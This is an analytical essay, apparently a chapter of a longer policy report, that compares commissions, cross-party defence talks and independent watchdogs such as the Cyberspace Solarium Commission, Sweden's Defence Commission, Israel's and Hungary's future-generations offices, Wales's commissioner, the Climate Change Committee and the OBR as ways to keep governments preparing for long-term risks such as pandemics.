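The National Resilience Committee records in its appendices that, besides holding hearings, members took part in a simulated emergency and visited the national situation centre, which gathers data for ministers in a crisis. They also held a discussion with university students and travelled to Finland. A simulation can expose gaps that a well-prepared witness would leave out. A visit lets members question the people who run another country's system, but neither activity gives them a right to see classified plans.

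A temporary committee has a deadline, so it can time its report to come just before a parliamentary decision. The peers published theirs eight days before a major vote on the government's cyber security bill (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). They wanted ministers to widen the scope of cyber regulation and give regulators enough resources to enforce it.

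But a committee of this kind ceases to exist once it has reported, so it cannot question ministers about their reply, which normally takes about two months. The Lords' Liaison Committee can call ministers back to follow up a finished inquiry, though its members may not have heard the evidence.

The earlier Lords committee on risk shows how much can get lost between one committee and the next. It reported in the 2021–22 session, and the House debated the report in January 2023. The peer who opened the debate recalled officials saying that a coronavirus pandemic might kill up to 100 people, but about 211,000 had died by then (Parallel Parliament). Ministers had put off that committee's request for a chief risk officer, and in 2026 a new group of peers started from the beginning and asked for a chief resilience officer.

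### Commissions that include officials and experts

The American defence act for the 2019 fiscal year created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission to develop a strategy against serious cyber attacks. Unusually, Congress required federal agencies to send their own representatives, who took four of the fourteen seats. Four legislators and six people from outside government held the rest. Senator Angus King, an independent, and Representative Mike Gallagher, a Republican, co-chaired the commission.

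*Recipe for Success* (2025) explains why officials were included. The account, by the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), is based partly on interviews with commissioners and staff. Suzanne Spaulding, one of the commissioners, explained that a commission usually works in secret and surprises the executive with a finished report. Officials then spend months reviewing it, and the administration may end before they decide what to do. On this commission, agencies could object while the proposals were still in draft. They also had a reason to take part, since Congress might otherwise pass laws they disliked.

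Commissioners met weekly, and staff conducted more than 300 interviews. Three task forces and a fourth group covering the remaining subjects developed the proposals, then tested rival strategies against hypothetical cyber attacks. They borrowed this method from President Eisenhower's 1953 Solarium exercise, in which teams argued for different ways of countering the Soviet Union. The final report was unclassified and fairly short, so that companies and ordinary readers could use it.

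The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's report came out in March 2020 with 82 recommendations, 54 of which staff had already turned into more than 250 pages of draft legislation. Jim Langevin, a commissioner, chaired a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee, and Senator Angus King sat on the Senate Armed Services Committee. They could therefore work on the defence bill, which Congress passes every year and which often carries other measures. Nine months after the report, that bill included 22 of the commission's provisions. One of them created a national cyber director's office, and Nextgov's *Cyberspace Solarium Commission turns five years old* (2025) credits the commission's legislators with a central part in creating it.

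The commission also benefited from luck. Cybersecurity had not yet divided the parties, and the commission had its text ready when Covid-19 disrupted ordinary lobbying, just as committee staff were looking for provisions to put in the bill.

After the commission's mandate ended, FDD housed a successor, CSC 2.0, to track and promote the recommendations. The counts below come from FDD, with those after 2021 taken from its *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2025).

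| Share of the 82 recommendations | Within a year of the report | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully implemented | 22% | 48% | 35% |
| Nearing implementation | 13% | 32% | 34% |
| On track | 44% | 12% | 17% |

The fall from 48% to 35% means about ten recommendations lost their "implemented" status in a year. FDD blames cuts at the federal cyber defence agency and in cyber diplomacy, and a lack of stable leadership in several departments. The Trump administration also abolished the council that gave companies legal protection to share information with officials. Most of these changes did not require Congress to repeal a law. After an act creates an office, later administrations still decide how well to staff it, and later Congresses decide how much to spend on it.

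The people who count the implemented recommendations have an interest in the result. Mark Montgomery, who ran the original commission, signed the 2025 assessment. Two weeks earlier, FDD had put the implemented share at three-quarters, which is close to the annual figures only if it includes recommendations "nearing" implementation. Still, the commission's supporters deserve some credit for publishing a fall in their own score.

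The political scientist Jordan Tama studied 51 national security commissions. Those the executive set up after a crisis had about half their recommendations carried out, while those without a crisis behind them generally had about 31% fully adopted. The Solarium commission had no crisis behind it, so its initial 48% looked excellent, but the later 35% looks fairly ordinary. The comparison is rough, because other commissions may also have lost some of their gains after Tama counted them.

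Congress used the same annual bill in 2021 to create the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. Senator Todd Young chaired it, and its members were legislators and outside experts. In April 2025 they called for at least $15 billion of federal spending over five years, largely so that China would not overtake the United States. That rivalry gives legislators a reason to support biotechnology policy even if they never think about an engineered pandemic. It could also shift the money towards industrial growth and away from precautions that slow companies down.

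Germany has an older form of mixed body, the Enquete commission, in which members of the Bundestag and outside experts study a broad subject together. A quarter of the Bundestag's members can force it to set one up, so an opposition with enough seats doesn't need the government's support. The commission on artificial intelligence, which ran from 2018 to 2020, had 19 legislators and 19 experts. Its final report was hundreds of pages long and included separate statements from members who disagreed.

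A commission is a good way to educate legislators and put their disagreements on record. It is less effective at getting a law passed, because no ministry is a party to its conclusions and it ends with its report. When ChatGPT was released, two years after the AI commission finished, nobody had the job of updating the commission's work.

### Standing talks between the parties

Sweden's Defence Commission is the forum in which the government and the parties in parliament consult on long-term defence policy, under a government decision of May 1999. The three largest parties have two members each and the other five have one each, according to The Local's *What is the Swedish Defence Commision?*. Its experts come from the armed forces, the prime minister's office and several ministries, including finance.

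*Anvisningar för Försvarsberedningens (Fö 1992:B) fortsatta arbete* (Försvarsdepartementet, 2026), the defence ministry's latest instructions to the commission's members, describes the cycle their work follows. In December 2022 the minister asked them to check progress on the 2020 defence plan, then propose a new one up to 2030 and consider the years to 2035 (Försvarsdepartementet, 2022). They delivered four reports between April 2023 and April 2024. The government sent parliament a bill in October 2024, and parliament approved it that December. In February 2026 the minister told the commission to follow up the new plan, identify obstacles and report by 20 November, about two months after a general election.

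The commission members who prepare each plan must examine how the last one turned out. They can also keep working together when they disagree. In April 2024 they agreed that Sweden needed two new army brigades and 10,000 conscripts a year by 2030 instead of 8,000, but they disagreed on the budget. The commission proposed raising annual spending from 119 billion kronor to 185 billion by 2030, or 2.6% of national income. The Centre Party wanted 3%. Peter Hultqvist, a Social Democrat and former defence minister, wanted a new tax to pay for the increase, but the prime minister rejected the tax.

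In June 2025, Sweden's government and opposition reached a larger deal. The Government of Sweden's *Agreement on defence* commits all eight parties to a defence spending target of 3.5% of national income by 2032. They would borrow up to 300 billion kronor between 2026 and 2034, of which up to 50 billion could go on civil defence, including stocks of food, medicines and fuel. Those stocks would also be useful in a pandemic or a failed harvest. The government's 2026 budget proposal then raised defence spending by 26.6 billion kronor, or 18%, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Tido parties increase defense appropriations by 26 billion*.

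The Swedish Defence Commission (2026) argued in its June interim report that a country cannot satisfactorily rebuild its defences once a risk has become a reality, so it should maintain them even when the world looks calmer. This lesson applies to most long-term risks, and Sweden learned it from experience. The commission already existed during the long period after the Cold War when the country ran down its forces, and it did not prevent the suspension of conscription in 2010. Standing talks can preserve whatever the parties agree on, including a decision to do less. Russia's war in Ukraine gave the parties a reason to do more in the 2020s, but no comparable event is likely to unite parties against an engineered pathogen before one appears.

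### What the more successful bodies have in common

The Solarium commission and the Swedish commission got further than the others in turning agreement into law. They worked in different political systems but followed much the same procedure:

1. Someone with power over the result, a legislature or a minister, asks for the work and sets a deadline.
2. The members include people who can carry the proposals, such as committee chairs or representatives with their party's confidence.
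3. Officials from the affected ministries take part from the beginning, so that they raise legal and practical problems before the report is final.
4. Members make the proposals precise enough to argue about. One Solarium task-force leader was happy for people to disagree with the drafts, since a vague recommendation would have hidden the disagreement.
5. Someone turns the result into legal text for a bill that the legislature already expects. The Solarium staff wrote much of theirs. In Sweden the government writes it, as it usually does in a parliamentary system.
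6. A named body checks progress after the vote and publishes what it finds.

The sixth step is easy to leave out because the original members have usually left. Members of the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 dealt with this by supporting a separate project that issued report cards on their recommendations. CSC 2.0 has done similar work for the Solarium commission. Sweden gives the job back to its commission.

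Two cases are not enough to show that the procedure causes success, and both concerned defence against hostile states, where parties often agree more easily. But the steps suit the difficulties that stalled the rule on screening DNA orders. A commission on that rule could include the chairs of the science and home affairs committees, with officials from the Home Office, the science ministry and the Treasury. The science ministry would have to state its objection in front of legislators from several parties, and the commission could publish a draft clause even if the ministry still opposed it.

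### Whether consensus avoids the hard choices

The Swedish deal of 2025 left out the question of who would pay, which had divided the commission a year earlier. In the Government of Sweden's *Cross-party agreement on historic rearmament* (2025), the parties all accepted that higher defence spending is permanent and needs permanent funding, but they gave themselves until the end of 2030 to present a path back to a balanced budget. Sweden holds general elections in September 2026 and September 2030, so the parties could fight both without telling voters which taxes would rise or which services would shrink. Jacobs found something similar in Thatcher's pension reform, where later pensioners bore the cost. The Swedish parties did at least cap the borrowing and set a 2035 deadline for balancing the budget.

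Parties can also agree on too little. According to *New report* (2026) by the Stockholm think tank Frivärld, experts it consulted considered the commission's earlier figure of 2.6% deeply insufficient. The parties moved to 3.5% because NATO was about to adopt that target, so the pressure for a more demanding plan came largely from outside. The Solarium commissioners were also tempted to ask for less. When they couldn't agree on a proposal, they considered whether it was worth the risk of minority statements that critics could use against the whole report. This probably helped them pass laws, but the share of recommendations adopted is a poor measure of ambition, because a commission can raise it by asking for less.

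The democratic objection is harder to answer. When all eight parties in Sweden's parliament support a spending target, a voter who thinks it too high has no party there to vote for, and can't easily judge any part of the case that rests on secret intelligence. Some outlets for dissent remain, though. Parliament voted on the 2024 plan in public, and the parties went on arguing about tax. Five of the commission's eleven members, all from the opposition, recorded disagreements with parts of the June 2026 report while supporting its main points.

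Parties should probably agree on the danger, a minimum level of protection and a review date, and leave the choice of taxes and methods to elections. The Swedish case suggests adding a default to the agreement, such as a specific tax that rises automatically if the parties have not found the money by a given year. Each party would then have a reason to propose something better before the deadline. A rule on screening DNA orders needs much less public money, so parties might agree on it more easily. But the cost would fall on a few companies, which would know which party to lobby for a delay.

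## Adding an independent watchdog

Parties can agree on a long-term programme and a ministry can accept responsibility for it without anyone checking that the work gets done. An independent watchdog is a body or commissioner outside ministerial control that does this checking and reports publicly on the government's performance. Israel and Hungary gave watchdogs for future generations strong powers but soon took them away. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, Britain's Climate Change Committee and the Office for Budget Responsibility, which checks the British public finances, cannot block decisions and have lasted longer.

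An official who finds a gap in a ministry's plans reports it to the minister, who may decide not to tell anyone else. A parliamentary committee can question the minister in public, but its members have other work, many belong to the governing party and an election may replace most of them. A watchdog has its own staff, takes no orders from a minister and can return to the same question after a change of government. Experiments by Jacobs and a colleague suggest that people doubt whether politicians will deliver benefits promised many years ahead. In *Enhancing the legitimacy of offices for future generations*, Smith (2019) infers that an impartial office could ease this doubt by continuing to press for those benefits.

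### From publishing to going to court

The table ranks a watchdog's possible powers from weakest to strongest.

| Power | What the government must do | Who has had it | How the government can get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish findings | Nothing | All five bodies | Ignore them |
| Demand information | Hand over documents | Israel's commissioner, the Office for Budget Responsibility | Claim that disclosure would harm national security |
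| Require a reply | Accept the advice or explain why not | The Climate Change Committee, the Welsh commissioner | Give a thin explanation |
| Delay a decision | Wait | Israel's commissioner, Hungary's ombudsman | Remove the power or the post |
| Go to court | Obey the ruling | Hungary's ombudsman | Change the law |

A watchdog's right to information matters more than it may seem. In a July 2026 House of Lords debate, reproduced by Westminster Brief, one peer complained that ministers had released only a redacted 14-page version of some findings from an intelligence assessment of how the collapse of nature could threaten food supplies, after repeated freedom of information requests. The Cabinet Office had also refused to send anyone to answer a Commons committee's questions. A watchdog with a legal right to the full text could have judged whether the withheld material mattered.

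The two strongest powers in the table are less useful against neglect than their ranking suggests, because they mostly stop a government from acting. If the science ministry blocks the rule on screening orders for synthetic DNA, the watchdog has no bill to delay, and a court has no breach to find unless a law already obliges ministers to act. The watchdog could still demand the ministry's papers, publish its objection and make the minister answer it.

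### Israel's commissioner

Joseph Lapid, leader of the liberal party Shinui, proposed Israel's Commission for Future Generations in 2000. According to the notes to his bill, politicians attend to what worries their present voters and hope that later problems will fall to another government. Lapid wanted members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, to elect the commissioner by secret ballot, and ministers to consult the commissioner before issuing certain regulations. The governing coalition would accept only an adviser inside parliament, paid from parliament's own budget (Shoham and Lamay, 2006, *Commission for Future Generations in the Knesset*). The Knesset passed this weaker version in March 2001. Shlomo Shoham, a retired judge who had been legal adviser to one of the Knesset's main committees, became the commissioner, with a budget for at most four professional staff.

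His powers were still considerable. According to a translation of the law published by the Knesset Commission for Future Generations, parliament's staff had to send him every bill. If he declared a bill particularly relevant to future generations, the committee handling it had to invite him and give him "reasonable time" to gather data and prepare an opinion. A summary of that opinion then went to the whole Knesset with the bill. He could attend any committee meeting, though he needed the chair's permission for secret ones. He could also demand documents from any body the state auditor inspected, unless a minister thought disclosure would endanger security, foreign relations or public safety. His remit covered twelve fields, including health, education and the economy, but not defence or foreign affairs.

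Shoham used the information power to get unpublished water pollution test results and the records of a committee that approved genetic experiments on people. He also demanded medical and inspection records from a state-run chemical plant that had closed in 2004, leaving contaminated land and many sick workers. When the government did nothing about the plant, he took the case to the press.

The right to reasonable time gave Shoham an implied power of delay. This was most valuable just before a budget vote, because the Knesset must dissolve itself if it does not pass the budget by March. The government wanted to postpone a law on bringing children with special needs into ordinary schools. Postponing it would have saved less than 1% of the budget. A few days before the vote on the 2003 budget, Shoham told officials that he would ask for time to write a fuller opinion if necessary. They dropped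 the postponement, and he never had to make a formal request.

This was an impressive result for a small office, though the account comes from Shoham and a colleague. It was also an odd case for a guardian of future generations, because the children were already alive. The law did not define future generations, so the commission defined them as starting with "the next baby to be born tomorrow morning". That definition was so broad that almost any bill could fall within the commission's remit, and members of parliament could reasonably question what role was left for them.

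The office had critics from the start. It opened while the government was cutting welfare, and newspapers called it a luxury. Knesset members soon introduced one bill to reduce its powers and another to abolish it. The publicity won it some public interest, but Shoham later wrote that criticism grew as more people heard from the commission. Orthodox politicians suspected him of a secular bias. According to a review by the Knesset's research service, cited by Smith, members' two main reasons for closing the commission were its cost and its authority to interfere in their work. One member objected that the commission had not separated facts from moral judgements and was "depriving us of our role", according to the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017).

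Israel's law protected the commissioner from arbitrary dismissal but did not guarantee a successor. The Speaker could dismiss Shoham only for misconduct, incapacity or a serious conviction, and only with a committee's agreement. But the deadline for appointing a successor applied only "if at all possible". Shoham's five-year term ended in 2006, the year Lapid left politics, and nobody replaced him. The Knesset formally abolished the commission in 2010.

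### Hungary's ombudsman

Hungary's office had more support outside parliament. The campaign group Protect the Future had lobbied for one since the 1990s, and parliament amended the law to create it in 2007. In 2008, Sándor Fülöp began a six-year term as the first Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations. He was an ombudsman, an official who investigates citizens' complaints about public bodies. His remit was mainly environmental, and so much narrower than Shoham's.

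Fülöp could investigate complaints, comment on draft laws and ask the highest courts to review legislation that might violate the constitution. He could also suspend official decisions, but he never did. He told Smith's researchers that his staff was too small to defend a suspension, and that using the power would have made him part of the government instead of its overseer.

In its first 14 months the office received 600 complaints and 30 draft laws. Fülöp described his two largest cases in a 2010 interview with Johnson and Asquith. In one, the defence ministry planned a radar station above Pécs, a city of 160,000, in the protected zone around a drinking-water reservoir. The city and a campaign group sued, and Fülöp's office supported them with four long legal submissions. After two years the Supreme Court cancelled the building permit.

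The other case was a 50-megawatt power station at Szerencs, near the Tokaj vineyards, which would have burned straw and needed 200 lorry round trips a day. Fülöp's office sued and lost, and by 2010 the case had reached the Supreme Court. By then, the project's financial backers had apparently withdrawn to avoid a long local conflict. Fülöp's detailed analysis of the plant also helped persuade the culture ministry to start work on a law protecting World Heritage sites, which Hungary had failed to produce for more than twenty years.

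In the same interview Fülöp said that parliament's environment committee supported him almost unanimously in practically every case. That year the right-wing party Fidesz won the election in a landslide, and in 2011 it brought in a new constitution. Smith argues that the constitution was meant to remove many checks on government. Fülöp was especially vulnerable because some of his best-known cases had set him against wealthy supporters of the governing party. Members of parliament also disagreed over the economic effects of his work.

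In 2012 the office became a deputy's post under the general ombudsman. The deputy has a tiny staff and cannot investigate or give an opinion without the general ombudsman's agreement. Smith suggests that even this post survived only because politicians had begun to describe protecting future generations and the environment in nationalist terms. *The Role of the Ombudsman*, by the general ombudsman's office (AJBH), is more favourable and maintains that the basic approach has not changed. It adds that two other specialist commissioners lost their independence in the same merger. Fülöp's enemies therefore probably explain only part of his office's demotion, since a government removing checks of every kind might well have weakened it anyway.

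### The Welsh commissioner

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires public bodies to set objectives for the well-being of Wales and to take account of how their decisions will affect later generations. The Future Generations Commissioner advises these bodies and checks their progress. In 2019 the duties applied to the Welsh Government and 43 other bodies.

The commissioner can review how a public body carries out its duties and recommend changes. The body must follow the recommendations or publish its reasons for doing something else. The commissioner cannot delay a bill or suspend a decision, and has no special rights in the Welsh parliament. A year before each Welsh election, the commissioner publishes an assessment of what public bodies need to improve. Derek Walker, the second commissioner, based the *Future Generations Report 2025* (Future Generations Commissioner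 for Wales, 2025) partly on two in-depth reviews and on discussions with hundreds of people from public bodies.

The Welsh Government appoints the commissioner and pays for the office, which is an obvious weak point in the office's independence. But the Act also has a second watchdog, the Auditor General for Wales, Adrian Crompton, who examines how public bodies apply it. In *No time to lose*, Audit Wales' April 2025 review of the Act's first ten years, he found good examples but concluded that the Act "is not driving the system-wide change that was intended". Some bodies had given it little or no explicit consideration, according to Audit Wales. Crompton urged them to treat long-term thinking as a question of value for money, since badly designed services leave later taxpayers with avoidable costs.

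A general duty to consider the future is hard to enforce because a public body can nearly always show that it considered something.

### The Climate Change Committee

Britain's Climate Change Committee can measure ministers' progress against numerical targets. The Climate Change Act 2008, as amended in 2019, requires the United Kingdom to reach net zero emissions by 2050. The government also has to set five-year caps on emissions, known as carbon budgets, about twelve years before each one starts. The committee, made up of independent experts, recommends the level of each cap. Ministers can choose a different level but must publish their reasons. The committee reports on progress to Parliament every summer, and the government has to reply by mid-October.

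The committee doesn't need the power to sue, because the Act places duties on the government that others can enforce in court. In 2022 and again in 2024, campaign groups persuaded the High Court that the government's plan for meeting its carbon budgets was unlawful.

The committee also checks how well the country is preparing for a hotter climate, but the Act sets no comparable target for this. The committee expects heatwaves to make 92% of existing homes overheat by 2050, and daily water supplies to fall five billion litres short in drier weather. The House of Commons Environmental Audit Committee's *New inquiry* (2026) reports that the watchdog has called the national approach to adaptation "not fit for purpose". The MPs on the Environmental Audit Committee opened their own inquiry into adaptation in September 2026.

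British emissions, meanwhile, have fallen to about half their 1990 level. Much of that is due to cheaper wind power and the decline of coal, so the contrast with adaptation is only rough evidence that targets help. But the committee is equally independent on emissions and adaptation, which suggests that independence alone is not enough.

The Act's future is less secure than it was. The Conservatives, who supported it in 2008, promised in October 2025 to repeal it.

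### The Office for Budget Responsibility

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) deals with public money rather than disasters, but it is a good example of a watchdog that ministers have kept despite finding it inconvenient. Under a 2011 law, it produces the government's official five-year economic forecasts twice a year and judges whether the government is meeting its own borrowing rules. It also reports every year on long-term risks to the public finances, with 50-year forecasts.

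The OBR has a legal right to any government information it reasonably needs, and officials must explain that information if asked. The House of Commons Treasury Committee must consent before the government can appoint or dismiss any of the OBR's three leaders. George Osborne, the chancellor who created the OBR, wanted "absolutely no doubt that this is an independent body", according to the Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026).

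The OBR's chair, Richard Hughes, resigned in December 2025 because outsiders had gained early access to one of its reports. Critics were already complaining about the OBR's forecasts and its power over government policy. The Treasury Committee opened an inquiry and reported in September 2026. The report's summary, *Don't shoot the messenger* (2026), rejects any fundamental change to the OBR's position or independence. The MPs concluded that people often call for reform because they want to spend more.

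The MPs also recommended an additional ten-year forecast, which would let governments show the benefits of investments that take longer than five years to pay off. It could help a minister argue for a flood defence that takes six years to build. But the borrowing rules would still use the five-year forecast, so the Treasury could still refuse the money. The MPs acknowledged that forecasts become less certain further ahead. They also asked the government to make time for Parliament to debate the 50-year forecasts.

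The government's lenders care about the OBR, an advantage few other watchdogs can copy. The Resolution Foundation's *The OBR 15 years on* applies estimates from academic studies to Britain's current debt and calculates that having such a body saves £37 billion to £55 billion a year in borrowing costs. This is a rough extrapolation, but a chancellor would be taking a risk by ignoring the lenders. In September 2022 Liz Truss's government announced large tax cuts without an OBR forecast, and its borrowing costs rose sharply within days. No comparable group would punish a government for ignoring a watchdog on pandemics.

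Even the OBR's legal protection has a gap, because Parliament can veto a bad appointment but cannot make the Treasury choose somebody quickly. The Treasury took more than six months to nominate a successor to Hughes, and MPs approved Jonathan Haskel only in July 2026.

### The proposed watchdog for emergencies

In her July 2024 report on Covid-19, Hallett proposed an independent statutory body to assess how ready the United Kingdom was for emergencies that affect the whole of society. It would advise the country's four governments and recommend what capacity they needed. She wanted an interim version running within a year, before Parliament passed the law creating the permanent body.

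The UK Government agreed that it needed more independent scrutiny to guard against groupthink, but did not agree that this required a new statutory body. It pointed out that the National Audit Office and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee already examine its work, and it also offered panels of outside experts. The Cabinet Office instructs the government's resilience academy to set up a panel for each of the worst risks in turn. Each panel has a chair from outside government. It reads the plans, interviews officials and makes recommendations to the Cabinet Office and the lead department. The government has promised to publish the panels' conclusions and what it has done about them, except for anything too sensitive. It planned a pilot for the second half of 2025 and expected the panels to start work in April 2026.

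The panels would do much of the assessment that Hallett wanted, and the promise to publish what the government has done comes close to a duty to reply. But it is only a promise, and the Cabinet Office can stop commissioning panels without asking Parliament. The Cabinet Office now helps prepare for these risks, so it would be deciding whether outsiders should examine its own work.

Some members of Parliament still want a permanent body. In the July 2026 Lords debate, Lord Harris, who chairs the National Preparedness Commission, asked for a law on national resilience and defence readiness. The law would require government departments, local authorities and large businesses to prepare for emergencies, and the government to report regularly. An independent body, "a bit like the Climate Change Committee", would check whether progress was adequate. He also wanted annual reports to Parliament and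 a committee in each House to examine them. Baroness Wheatcroft said she had often seen companies assume they had dealt with a risk once they had put it on a register. Ministers had promised a defence readiness bill for early 2026 but had not introduced it by the time of the debate.

If Parliament wanted a body like the Climate Change Committee, it would have to decide what the body should measure progress against. Targets for precautions would be more sensible than a target for the probability of a pandemic. For example, a law could set minimum stocks of food, protective equipment or spare transformers, which the body could count. One peer in the debate said that Switzerland stores enough food for three months and is considering twelve, while British ministers had told her that they were not considering public food stocks. The danger is that ministries would build up the stocks being counted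 and neglect work that is harder to count, such as detecting a new disease early.

### Who can speak for people not yet born

The Knesset members who objected to Shoham had a serious argument. Future people cannot elect a guardian, give instructions or complain that the guardian has misunderstood them. An unelected official can therefore obstruct elected politicians while claiming to speak for people nobody can consult.

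Drawing on the political theorist Pierre Rosanvallon, Smith replies that these offices get their authority indirectly from voters, because an elected legislature creates them to correct a weakness in its own decisions and can abolish them. None has had the constitutional protection that lets some courts overrule parliaments. Most can only advise. For example, a minister who disagrees with the Welsh commissioner can refuse the advice and explain why to voters.

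This reply is convincing for Wales but less so for Israel. Shoham formally had little more than a right to be heard, but he could threaten an early election by asking for time just before a budget deadline, so legislators were right to think he had real power. Relying on the legislature's power to abolish an office also has a drawback, because the more easily politicians can close a watchdog, the less it can restrain them.

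*Four Branches Model of Government* (Tremmel, 2021) proposes giving such offices the right to initiate laws rather than delay or prevent them. Elected members would then decide whether to pass them. Shoham's commission worked partly this way. Two members introduced its bill to make sustainable development a constitutional right, and the governing coalition insisted on making it an ordinary law. A right to propose laws also suits neglected dangers better than a right to delay laws, because a watchdog could itself put the missing DNA rule before parliament.

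It is also hard to know what future people will want. They will disagree among themselves, and a policy that helps some may harm others. Shoham said he tried to leave them the widest range of choices, but deciding which choices to keep open is a political judgement. Some theorists would replace the single commissioner with a panel, perhaps with separate members for the near and distant future. Smith prefers to bring in randomly selected citizens, who would study a question together before making recommendations. The Welsh office asked 1,300 people for their views on its plan for 2017 to 2023. Such consultation can reveal people's priorities but gives them little chance to work through difficult trade-offs.

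The objection is weaker when a watchdog deals only with catastrophes. People in 2100 may disagree about religion or economic growth, but almost anything they want will require a functioning society. A watchdog doesn't need to guess their values to report that the country has no plan for several years of failed harvests. But elected politicians should decide how much present taxpayers spend on such a plan.

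### Why some watchdogs lasted

The watchdogs that have survived mostly check ministers against duties or targets that elected politicians set. Shoham had to decide for himself what future generations needed, so his opponents could treat his advice as his personal politics. The surviving watchdogs can embarrass ministers or make them explain themselves, but they cannot delay a decision. Neither Shoham's office nor Fülöp's survived, even though Shoham seldom used his power of delay and Fülöp never used his power to suspend decisions.

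Allies seem to help a watchdog if the government needs them. The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has the support of the government's lenders, while Sándor Fülöp, Hungary's ombudsman for future generations, had the support of campaigners and local communities, whom the governing party, Fidesz, could ignore at little political risk.

These patterns come from only five cases. All three surviving watchdogs are in the United Kingdom, so their survival may owe as much to British politics as to their design. The Climate Change Committee and the OBR have outlasted the governments that created them. The Welsh commissioner had an easier first decade, because Labour, whose government introduced the Act, led every Welsh government until the 2026 election.

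A watchdog without strong powers can also be abolished. The American Congress set up an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on scientific developments. The office could not delay anything, but a new majority closed it in the mid-1990s, citing its cost and a belief that its work had become political, as *Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures* recounts. Knesset members made much the same complaints about Shoham.

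Legislators can at least close the gap in Israel's law without giving a watchdog more power over them. They can set a deadline for appointing each new commissioner and let a deputy use the full powers of the post until it is filled.

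## Getting officials and legislators to work together

A committee or watchdog can judge a government's preparations only if it can find out what officials know, because officials assess the risks, write the plans and attend the meetings where ministries disagree. But officials work for ministers and must stay politically neutral. An official who told a committee that the minister had ignored a danger would be joining a political argument, and later ministers might doubt that official's neutrality. If officials only repeat the minister's case, though, legislators learn little to help them hold the minister to account.

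Britain handles this difficulty mainly with rules on what officials may say at a hearing. Finland and New Zealand have also had officials write regularly about the future, so that legislators receive analysis before something goes wrong and there is an argument about it. In June 2026 New Zealand cut the number of these briefings from 34 every three years to one.

### What British officials may tell a committee

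Select committees investigate the work of British ministries. Officials who appear before these committees follow the Cabinet Office's *Giving Evidence to Select Committees* (2014), usually known as the Osmotherly Rules. Under this guidance, officials speak for their minister and under the minister's direction. They should explain what the policy is, why ministers chose it and how far it has worked. As far as possible they should avoid discussing the merits of other policies or what they advised, and they should not give their personal opinions. If members press them, they should reply that the question is one for the minister.

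Suppose a committee asks about the rule on screening orders for synthetic DNA, which the science ministry has blocked.

| Question | What the official should do |
|---|---|
| How many companies already check their orders? | Answer |
| Why is screening still voluntary? | Give the ministers' reasons |
| Would a compulsory rule work better? | Refer the committee to the minister |
| Did you advise the minister to support one? | Refer the committee to the minister |
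| Which groups could carry out an attack? | Explain that any answer would have to be confidential |

The committee can therefore learn the facts and the government's position, but not whether officials argued for the precaution and were overruled, which may be what members most need to know about a neglected risk.

Two kinds of official can tell a parliamentary committee more than other officials can. The accounting officer, normally a ministry's permanent secretary, answers personally to Parliament for how the ministry uses its money, including whether a plan is feasible and good value. The official in charge of a major project must explain their own decisions, and can also disclose any change by a minister that affected the project's cost or timetable, along with their own advice on that change. A committee may therefore find out more about a delayed vaccine factory than about a decision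 not to build one.

The guidance binds officials but not Parliament, which has never endorsed it, as Vize notes in Civil Service World. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *The accountability of civil servants* describes it as an executive document that places no restrictions on committees. A committee can order a particular official to attend, and the House can enforce the order. But the official would still have to follow the minister's instructions, and so might be unable to answer the committee's questions. The Institute for Government (2013), a think tank, concluded that rewriting the rules would not be enough and that committees and ministries both had to change how they behave.

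The system also depends on ministers appearing before committees to answer the questions officials pass to them. In July 2026 the chair of the Commons Liaison Committee, which speaks for the select committees, wrote to the government about ministers' attendance. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Chair to the Leader of the House* (2026), a summary of the correspondence, reports that the Home Affairs Committee had struggled to get regular sessions with the home secretary. The Liaison Committee expects every secretary of state to appear at least three times a year. The Home Office is the lead department for the deliberate release of a pathogen, so if the home secretary did not appear, the most important questions on that subject would go unanswered.

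### Finland's exchange of reports

Finnish officials and legislators have a regular reason to discuss the long term. The exchange rests on the resolution that parliament passed in the early 1990s in place of a constitutional clause, and it now runs in four steps:

1. Before a general election, the ministries publish futures reviews written by their officials.
2. Once in each parliamentary term, the government sends parliament a report on the future, currently in two parts.
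3. The committee for the future takes evidence and drafts a reply, and parliament adopts a resolution telling the government what it expects.
4. The government reports back on what it has done about parliament's resolutions.

The latest round began in September 2025 with Valtioneuvosto's *Tulevaisuusselonteon 1. osa* (2025), the first part of the government's report. Officials from every ministry wrote it together. They described four scenarios for the world in 2045: countries cooperate, technology giants dominate, rival blocs form, or the existing order breaks down. They also included "wild cards", such as an ice age in Europe and the loss of satellites to space debris. The organisers also held 40 discussions with the public, especially young people.

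Prime Minister Petteri Orpo presented the report to parliament on 21 October, according to the Finnish Parliament's record of the debate, *Punkt i protokollet PR 99/2025 rd* (2025). Parliament referred it to the committee for the future and invited 16 other committees to comment, and seven did. According to the committee's *Valiokunnan mietintö TuVM 1/2026 vp* (Tulevaisuusvaliokunta, 2026), it asked experts in the autumn to assess the quality of the report. It then chose seven themes, including the threats and opportunities of AI, and held a second set of hearings on them in the spring. All twelve ministries sent written evidence.

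Experts thought the report was systematic and of high quality but too general. The officials had not estimated how likely any scenario was, which makes it hard for ministers to set priorities. Britain's analysis of chronic risks has the same weakness. Several experts also thought the report gave too little weight to ecological tipping points, where gradual damage suddenly accelerates and becomes irreversible. The report also listed measures without considering who should carry them out.

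Parliament adopted its eight-point resolution in May 2026 (Eduskunta, *Eduskunnan kirjelmä EK 25/2026 vp*, 2026). In the first point, it asks for the ministries' joint report about a year before each election, so that all the parties can draw on it. It wants the second part, which covers a single theme chosen by the government, at the start of the term. That would leave time to begin the measures before the next election. The change is sensible because a report that arrives late in a term mostly creates work for the next government, which may not want it.

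In an interview in the Rathenau Instituut's *Our foreign partners (6): The Finnish Committee for the Future*, Maria Höyssä, an adviser to the committee, calls these resolutions its most powerful weapon because the government has to follow them up. The resolutions have changed how the government produces its reports. The prime minister's office used to write them largely by itself, until parliament asked it to make more use of the ministries' own studies. Another resolution, from the previous round, led all the ministries to work on the 2025 report.

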